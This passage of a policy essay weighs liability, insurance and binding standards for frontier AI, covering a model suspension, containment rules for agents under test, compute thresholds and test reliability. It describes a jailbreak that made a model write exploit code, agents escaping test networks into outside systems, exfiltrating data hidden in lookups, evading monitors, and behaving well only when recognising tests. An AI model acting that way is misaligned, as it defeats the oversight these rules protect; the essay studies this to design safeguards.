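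That early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and no jury decided the case itself. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. As a result, no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, ordinary negligence applies.

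The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They say that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on suicide, Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. That defence seems weak if the misuse was foreseeable, because a company that knows teenagers will ask about suicide can design the product to handle those questions. Ramakrishnan still treated the family's claims as allegations in a 2026 article.

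In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family blames ChatGPT for designing the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These suits may already be changing products. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 because of the Raine case. But each of these suits involves one identifiable victim and a written record of the conversation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

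### What nuclear liability offers

Nuclear power is the main precedent for combining strict liability with insurance. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident without proof of fault, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. In return, countries may cap the operator's liability, and governments often fund part of the compensation.

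The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has much the same effect through different legal means. Each large plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Congress then decides whether to provide more.

| Part of nuclear liability | Benefit | Would it suit AI? |
|---|---|---|
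| Strict liability for the operator | Victims know whom to sue | Yes for a developer's own tests, but less clearly once other companies use the model |
| Compulsory insurance | Money is available, and insurers have a reason to check safety | Yes, if insurers can estimate the risk |
| Shared contributions | Each company has a reason to watch its rivals | Perhaps, but there are few frontier developers to share the cost |
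| A cap on liability | Companies can get insurance and investment | Poorly, because developers would stop paying for harm above the cap |
| Government money | Victims get paid after a very large accident | Yes for compensation, but not as a way to make developers careful |

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model because it caps liability. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, so the law can concentrate on compensation. But no regulator can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe. If liability were capped at $16 billion, a developer that caused a $1 trillion catastrophe would pay for less than 2% of the harm. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, but a legal cap would be worse because the developer would stay in business and could take more risks. A government could still guarantee compensation to victims without limiting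 what it later recovers from the developer.

### What insurers will cover

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. This would give someone more cautious than an optimistic chief executive a say in deployment. But an insurer's approval is only as reliable as its tests, as the Brockton explosion showed.

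Insurers already offered some AI cover in 2025. In May, underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy with Armilla, a Canadian start-up, for companies that face legal claims because an AI tool performs badly. A policy like this suits a business whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, but its cover falls far short of what an AI escape causing $50 billion in damage would require.

Other insurers were trying to reduce their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Insurers are cautious partly because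 thousands of customers may use the same model. If a fault costs 10,000 insured companies $1 million each on the same day, the insurers owe $10 billion.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers. Their co-authors include Weil, Ramakrishnan and staff of the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market.

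A compulsory scheme would also need a public authority to set the amount of cover, which would again mean judging how dangerous a model is before anyone has been hurt. Weil says that regulators would have to estimate the most harm each system was likely to cause, and that insurers would need similar tests to set their prices. If the required amount is too low, developers can ignore the largest risks, but if it is so high that no insurer will provide it, only developers rich enough to cover themselves can release a model.

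## The case against binding global standards now

Many opponents of binding global standards would accept some rules for AI. Some argue that a country should govern its own AI industry and must not fall behind its rivals. Others fear that the largest developers will write the rules to suit themselves, or that governments will use the rules against companies they dislike. Opponents also object that nobody yet knows what to test for. Only the national sovereignty argument applies to every binding global standard. The other objections depend on who writes a standard, who enforces it and how easily it can change, so a better design could at least partly answer them.

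### Sovereignty and the race with China

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. He added that the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His administration has since signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, but it has accepted no international rule.

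The sovereignty argument holds that even a well-designed global standard is wrong if it binds the United States from outside. Americans can vote out a president who regulates AI badly but not an international body, and governments with no AI industry of their own would have a say in that body.

Supporters of global standards can reply that countries join treaties by choice, and that the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would leave inspections and fines to each national government. Other countries also have sovereignty to protect. American AI agents can break into banks in Barbados, which has no vote in American elections. These arguments will not persuade someone who objects to any outside authority over American companies.

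A separate argument concerns competition with China. The day before his UN General Assembly speech, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*.

But a rule that both countries obeyed should leave that lead roughly unchanged. The competition argument therefore counts against rules that China can ignore or secretly break, so reliable checks on compliance are essential. Guterres reminded the assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed shared dangers during the Cold War. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to hold talks on AI.

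Trump also doubts that the danger is real. He told the assembly that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Yet in June his administration had considered two AI models dangerous enough to cut off every foreign user.

### Rules written by the leading companies

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development and asked the US government to loosen antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called this request a red flag. "It shouldn't be a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar," he said, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He accused those companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure,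 likewise said the calls to slow down came from companies "at the top of the class" that wanted to stay there.

Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticised. He does not oppose all common standards. He asked for a process with more participants, and two months later Cohere signed the Paris declaration.

American building rules show how this kind of capture can happen. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, considered whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a wall. Many states and cities gave the code legal force. Makers of steel conduit argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, which may have been a fair concern. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and paid their expenses. The proposal to allow plastic lost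 by 394 votes to 390, so the recruits decided the outcome.

A plastic conduit maker sued, and a jury put its lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. The US Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A broad antitrust exemption for AI companies could remove the remedy that the conduit maker used, which gives Gomez's complaint about antitrust law more weight.

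A standard can also favour large companies even if they didn't dominate the meetings where it was written. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend half.

The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as the American state laws do with their $500 million revenue threshold. The EU also exempts many open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and run) from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. That limit is sensible because a small company might train a dangerous model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. An exemption from paperwork is therefore easier to defend than an exemption from a containment rule. Open-weight developers could obey a containment rule like anyone else, since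 it applies to testing before release.

The capture argument counts against adopting a private code without checking who voted for it and who paid for their travel, but not against a standard that governments write themselves with small developers and independent researchers taking part.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, warned after the November elections that the government could use a safety law to shut down models from companies it doesn't like or censor models whose answers displease officials. Cato's main evidence is the government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026.

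Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

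At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it switched the models off for everyone.

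In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use and did not mention cybersecurity. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns such use by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, also covered Canadians and Germans. Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

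The two sides disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) replies that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was as grave as Sacks claimed.

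The order also came while Anthropic was feuding with the Pentagon and fighting in court its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Without a published reason, it was difficult to rule out that Lutnick had acted out of spite, though this doesn't prove that he did.

### What review was available

The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

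Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to send it. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as an export. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some answers might count as controlled technology. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, apparently because existing law did not clearly do so.

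Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets the public comment on new federal rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted most export-control work from both provisions (statute text, GovInfo). Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody had published the criteria for getting one. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked twelve questions, seeking those criteria, the evidence behind the order and the name of whoever could lift it, and requested answers by 26 June.

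A customer, Legion, went to court first. The American company makes software for lawyers and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It sued on 23 June and described the harm from losing Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful.

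Private negotiation ended the suspension. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government can fairly say its order produced a quick fix, but nobody outside the talks could tell whether the fix was necessary or what another developer should do to avoid a similar order.

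### A judge and a clear trigger

The suspension is strong evidence that officials will use a broad power with little explanation. It is weaker evidence against safety standards, because Lutnick wasn't enforcing one; he used an export law that Congress had not written for AI models. Just Security warns that without wider safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off orders to use.

Critics of the order mostly wanted a proper law. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a commentary for Cato, Frazier (2026) objected that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, that developers had no warning and that the government had treated similar models differently. He asked Congress for a framework. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

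Cato's own conditions would make such a law much harder to abuse. The trigger for a shutdown should be as objective as possible, such as the threshold for catastrophic harm in a draft bill from Anthropic. One named agency should bring the case under explicit criteria. It should have to prove its case to a judge before shutting anything down, with a faster hearing in an emergency.

Under these conditions, Lutnick would have needed to persuade a judge that a jailbreak of Fable 5 threatened a catastrophe. Anthropic could have answered that Haiku 4.5 produced the same code. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost, though it may have had secret evidence it could have shown the judge in private.

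Under Cato's conditions, an escaped agent could do serious damage before a judge reviews the case, and the developer would hold most of the evidence the government needs. ARI's proposal addresses the first problem by letting officials act immediately for 72 hours. Cato would object to officials acting alone, but even the 72-hour limit would have ended the June order on 15 June unless a court had extended it. To meet its burden of proof, the agency would also need the power to demand a developer's test results.

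A treaty raises the same problem in many countries at once. Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, every member would need some power to stop a model's development. The treaty could require each member to provide court review, but this would protect nobody in a country where judges obey the government. The abuse argument therefore supports keeping shutdown powers narrow and being careful about which governments a treaty gives them to, but it is a poor reason to reject a standard that relies on fines or compensation, because courts can review those before anybody pays.

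### Fixing the test too early

Even an honest government with good judges could enforce the wrong test. Anthropic wrote after the suspension that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a way to measure this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

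Suppose a treaty signed in June had banned any model that a user could trick into writing code to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic says all the models it tested could write the code in the Amazon report, so the ban might have covered nearly every model on the market and done little to identify the dangerous ones.

A ban on models with a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be better targeted. But whether a model passed would depend on how long testers searched. If they find such jailbreaks at random, on average once every 5,000 hours of work, a model has about a 90% chance of passing a 500-hour test and only about a 14% chance of passing a 10,000-hour one. There is no agreement on how many hours are enough. A stricter test could also push developers to block more harmless requests, including those from people trying to repair their own software.

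Gomez makes a related complaint about estimates of the chance of human extinction. He says a figure such as 10% is "not a mathematical result" and that quoting it misleads the public. This is a fair objection to any standard built on such numbers. But an uncertain risk may still be large, and many useful rules don't depend on an exact figure.

The early boiler rules show one way to act under uncertainty. Massachusetts couldn't test for hidden cracks, but it could make owners run old lap-seam boilers at lower pressure. Regulators can also separate a duty from the test for it. A treaty could include the containment rule and leave the checks to a technical annex that expires every two years unless members renew it. Members could then replace a bad test without renegotiating the treaty, although each renewal vote would also give lobbyists a chance to weaken the annex.

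The objection that standards are premature is therefore a good one against a permanent pass mark for jailbreaks, but much weaker against a containment rule. Engineers already know how to keep a test computer off the internet, and the agents that escaped in July reached other companies' systems when there was still no agreed way to score a jailbreak.

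## Can a safety requirement be written so that a breach is clear?

The containment rule needs wording that a court can apply if it is to bind developers. It is still only a loose idea, but a legislature could turn it into law in at least five ways.

- A flat prohibition: no agent under test may connect to a computer system outside the test environment unless that system's owner has agreed in writing.
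- A failure limit: in a prescribed test, agents must escape in no more than one run in 10,000.
- A required procedure: before every test, two engineers must check that the environment has no route to the internet, and sign a record.
- A safety case: no test may start until an approved reviewer has accepted the developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk of escape is acceptably low.
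- A duty of care: the developer must take reasonable care to prevent escapes.

| Draft | What counts as a breach | Who can judge it | How fast it dates | How to comply and still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Any connection without permission | Anyone with complete network logs | Slowly | Relabel the test as ordinary internal use |
| Failure limit | A measured rate above the limit | A laboratory that can run the test | Perhaps within a year | Train agents to behave in that one test |
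| Procedure | A missing check or signature | An inspector who knows little about AI | Whenever agents learn a new way out | Sign after a careless look |
| Safety case | No accepted case, or a test that departs from it | An expert reviewer | The duty slowly, but each case with every new model | Write a persuasive case for a weak reviewer |
| Duty of care | Less care than a court finds reasonable | A judge or jury, usually after harm | Hardly at all | Follow bad habits that the whole industry shares |

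Suppose a developer's agents escape in 3 of 100,000 runs of the prescribed test, two engineers check the environment, and a reviewer accepts the safety case. An agent then finds an unknown flaw in the network-filtering software and gets into a hospital's server. The developer has broken the prohibition, but it has met the failure limit, followed the procedure and satisfied the safety case requirement. It has probably taken reasonable care too. If instead only one engineer checks the environment and no agent escapes, the developer has broken only the procedure.

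The prohibition is the only draft under which the hospital can be sure that somebody broke the law. It is also the harshest, because a careful developer can break it through bad luck, and it gives engineers no instructions. Under the failure limit, a developer that runs a million tests a year could have about 100 escapes and still comply, so the limit would have to get stricter as the number of runs grows.

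Even a flat prohibition needs careful definitions. Read literally, a ban on sending data to outside servers would prohibit an agent from looking up any web address, because each lookup sends a query to such a server. But if the law exempts lookups, an agent could send out data hidden in them. Experts who drafted the United Nations rules on automated driving had a similar problem in May 2026. One proposed counting animals as "other road users", and others asked whether a car should then have to respond to insects, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. They postponed the question.

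Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules, which set out in advance what people must do, and principles, which leave much of that to whoever applies the law later. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write, while principles cost more to apply because companies and courts have to work out their meaning case by case. Rules therefore cost less overall when the same kind of conduct happens often. Developers test agents all the time, so a rule suits containment during tests. Decisions to release unusually capable models are rarer and differ each time, so a principle or a safety case suits them better.

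A statute could combine the drafts. The prohibition would protect outsiders, the procedure would set the minimum engineers have to do, and only developers of the most capable agents would need a safety case.

### Who has to obey

A company also needs to know whether the law applies to it. Most frontier AI laws use training compute as the first test, because a developer can plan and record it. According to CSIS, the EU's documentation and copyright duties apply from 10^23 operations, and its systemic-risk duties from 10^25. California's main duties begin at 10^26.

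A threshold of 10^26 operations covers far fewer models than one of 10^25. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The three did not include an Anthropic model, although the Washington Examiner named Anthropic as a company covered by the Illinois law, which also uses 10^26. Developers rarely publish their compute figures, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model crosses a threshold, even when its developer can.

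Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. After the main training run, developers train a model further on particular skills. California counts this later training too, but a small amount can add a lot of ability. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 10^25 to train it on hacking exercises, the total of 9 × 10^25 is still below California's threshold, even though the later training may be the main reason the model is dangerous.

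A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. New York's bill once covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators later removed this provision. CSIS links it to worries about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and points out that the provision would have missed small, powerful models built in other ways.

Using more computation at run time further weakens a training-compute threshold. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer or try a task many times. If an agent breaks into a certain kind of network in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of getting in at least once. None of that computation counts as training. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that later training and run-time computation have significantly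 improved models' performance on complex problems. Their report for the World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. It adds that the frontier also depends on the tools and permissions an AI system has.

A threshold based on a model's capabilities would track the danger more closely. It might cover any model that can break into a typical company's network without help. But somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason to test it badly.

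Revenue, the other threshold in the state laws, is much easier to check because accountants already measure it, but it has little to do with danger, since a start-up with no sales can train a harmful model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so.

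The EU lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the numerical threshold. California's legislators considered and then dropped a weaker version for SB 53, under which the attorney general could only have proposed that the legislature extend the law. Designation seems the better method because it can cover models that a threshold misses, and the company knows that the rules apply to it once it receives the decision.

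The containment rule hardly needs a size threshold, because a small company can meet the basic duty by keeping its test machine offline. The rule could apply to anyone who gives an agent under test the means to run code and open network connections. Compute and revenue thresholds are needed only to decide who must also write a safety case or pay for an audit.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

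The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS reports that other American bills used 100 deaths, and that SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million.

Figures like these work well after a disaster, when officials can count the deaths and losses, but they are little help to an engineer deciding whether a test environment is safe enough. Suppose two developers leave the same gap in their networks. One developer's agent gets out and reaches only an empty server, while the other's reaches a hospital's systems and 60 patients die. Both developers were equally careless, and neither knew beforehand which outcome it would get.

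The state laws are meant to deal with this by referring to risk instead of actual harm. In California, the risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability for a catastrophe. If an escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing more than 50 people, one developer might treat that risk as material while another, in good faith, might not.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" has a much lower threshold, which a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach can meet. A breach of a hospital's computer systems could therefore count even if nobody died. The definition still describes an outcome, but that suits its main purpose of deciding when a company must report. Outcomes are also good triggers for investigations, but a rule about conduct has to name something the developer can do or avoid at the time.

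### Numbers in aviation and industry

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical target. European and American regulators expect a system failure that would destroy an aircraft to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

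Nobody can directly test whether a system meets a target of at most one failure per billion hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent pumps fails once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once per ten billion hours, which meets the target. But if dirty fuel can stop both pumps at once, the calculation is wrong.

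IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment in places such as chemical plants, has four "safety integrity levels". For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency valve, level 1 allows at most one failure in 10 demands, and each further level is ten times stricter. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every 10 years, and the owner and regulator will accept one explosion every 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in level 2.

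Both methods depend on failure data. Manufacturers and operators have watched thousands of nearly identical pumps, valves and sensors wear out under known conditions. AI agents have no comparable history, and developers replace their models within months, so data from one model may not apply to the next. Many countries also lack a system for collecting failure data. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

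More data would not fully solve the problem, because an agent's failures are not random in the way a valve's are. Suppose a network filter stops all but one in 1,000 escape attempts, and a monitoring model misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that an attempt gets past both. The real chance could be far higher, because an agent that has found a way through the filter may also be good at avoiding the monitor, and if the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may share the agent's blind spots.

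For software, aviation regulators and IEC 61508 require stricter design, review and testing as the consequences of a failure get worse, rather than relying on failure rates. So the fields that AI regulators are most often told to copy use required procedures where they lack good numbers. A limit of one escape in 10,000 runs may still be useful for comparing test environments, but it would lack the kind of evidence that supports a failure-rate limit for a valve.

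### The rules for automated driving

The closest precedent for a global AI safety standard is two UN rules for self-driving vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved them on 24 June 2026, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

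The two rules have similar technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation binds the members that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The other rule is a "global technical regulation" under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to adopt into its own law.

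UN News had expected the binding version, Regulation No. 185, to take effect about a month after the vote. But on 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified members that it was a draft, which would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before late January 2027.

Under both rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system, and a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, monitor it after sale, report significant safety events and equip vehicles to record safety data. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), points out that the global technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements.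 One provision reads, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

The benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver, which people can calculate in different ways. Under GlobalAutoRegs' proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach would be presumed better. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead defined a risk as unreasonable if it was higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Suppose all drivers together have 10 serious crashes per 100 million kilometres, and sober, attentive drivers have 6. A system with 8 would pass the 2022 test but could fail the "competent and careful" test.

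In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper showing that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some of its assessments match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Japan raised the problem of cars driven entirely by a single AI model. Investigators can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and they may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Frontier models share this problem, so a safety case for one will have to rely heavily on its behavior in tests.

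Mutual recognition, where countries accept each other's safety assessments, makes vague wording more of a concern. Japan can accept a German measurement of braking distance if it trusts that the distance was measured correctly, but accepting a German decision that a safety case is good enough requires trusting the German authority's judgement. Manufacturers may also take weak safety cases to the most lenient authority.

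Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. It notes that federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that can't adopt a global regulation is expected to explain why in writing, according to the American road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). China has published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

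The UN rules show that rival powers can agree on a safety case as the way to prove safety, but not yet that two authorities would reach the same verdict on one. Vehicle regulators can also compare the system with human drivers and use crash data, advantages that AI regulators lack. In October the Commission presented research that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether simple measures, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, could distinguish crashes from normal driving.

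The containment rule does have a human comparator, though. Companies hire security testers to attack their computers within an agreed scope, and a competent tester doesn't break into another company's computers to complete the test. A court could expect a developer to keep its agents within the same limits.

### How tests expire

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath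 problems.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair faults in real software. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. If a law had set a 90% threshold on this test, a model might have reached it partly by reproducing answers from its training data. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

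These tests measure skill, but a safety test could fail in the same ways. Once a regulator publishes a containment test, developers can train agents to pass it, and those agents may still escape from a different environment. Keeping the test secret would help, but then developers could not check beforehand whether they complied. A fair compromise is to publish the type of test and the pass mark but change the tasks each time.

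### Fixing the goal and updating the test

The usual answer to tests going out of date is to have the law fix the goal and an expert body update the test, as in a treaty with a renewable technical annex. This is broadly right for containment, because the goal will outlast any list of network checks. The UN's vehicle experts work this way. They have planned a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028, and in October they held the first of a series of workshops on how to apply the new rules.

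The weak point of an expert body is speed. The UN group had been drafting since 2019, and the objection period for Regulation No. 185 alone lasts six months. European AI standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support. By the time an expert body on that timetable approved its first test, models could already be scoring near the maximum on it. The body would need the power to replace a test within weeks, and it would need to publish its reasons and give developers a short, fixed period to adapt.

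Developers also need to know which version of a test applies to an incident. If an agent escapes in March and the experts tighten the test in April, a court should use the March version. If a test expires before its replacement is ready, the underlying duty should still bind developers in the meantime.

Legislators should set the limit itself, or at least have to approve any decision to relax it, as with unequal treatment in recruitment software. If experts relax the limit from one escape in 10,000 runs to one in 1,000 because developers find it hard to meet, they have changed the goal.

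A fairly cheap experiment would show which draft of the containment rule is clearest. A regulator could give the files from 50 real escapes and near misses to several panels of judges and engineers, each working separately, and ask whether the developer had broken each version of the rule. If the panels agreed on 48 cases under the prohibition and only 30 under the safety case, legislators would know how much clarity they would lose by choosing the more flexible safety case. Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, vehicle authorities could run a similar test by independently assessing the same safety case.

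To find out whether the clearest draft also makes people safer, researchers would have to follow developers for several years and compare their results in the prescribed test with the number of escapes that happen outside it. If developers with good results have just as many escapes as the others, the failure limit is measuring the wrong thing, even if a breach is easy to prove.

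## Can a breach be detected and proved?

An agent that escapes in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test runs without escaping. So 300 clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the escape rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n independent clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/n at that confidence level. A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that an agent meets a failure limit of one in 10,000, and about 3 million for a limit of one in a million.

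A regulator has a similar problem when it tries to prove a breach. A developer exactly at the limit of one escape in 10,000 runs would expect three in 30,000, but could have five through bad luck. The regulator would need to see at least seven to be 95% confident that the rate was too high. Between one and six escapes would prove neither compliance nor a breach.

More runs narrow this gap only if they resemble real use. If the test network lacks the kind of server that an agent can break into, even a million clean runs there don't show how the agent would behave on a network that has one.

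### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also fails if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of its tests and never tries to escape during those. Only 30 of the 300 clean runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its escape rate in those conditions rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit on its escape rate outside tests, however many there are.

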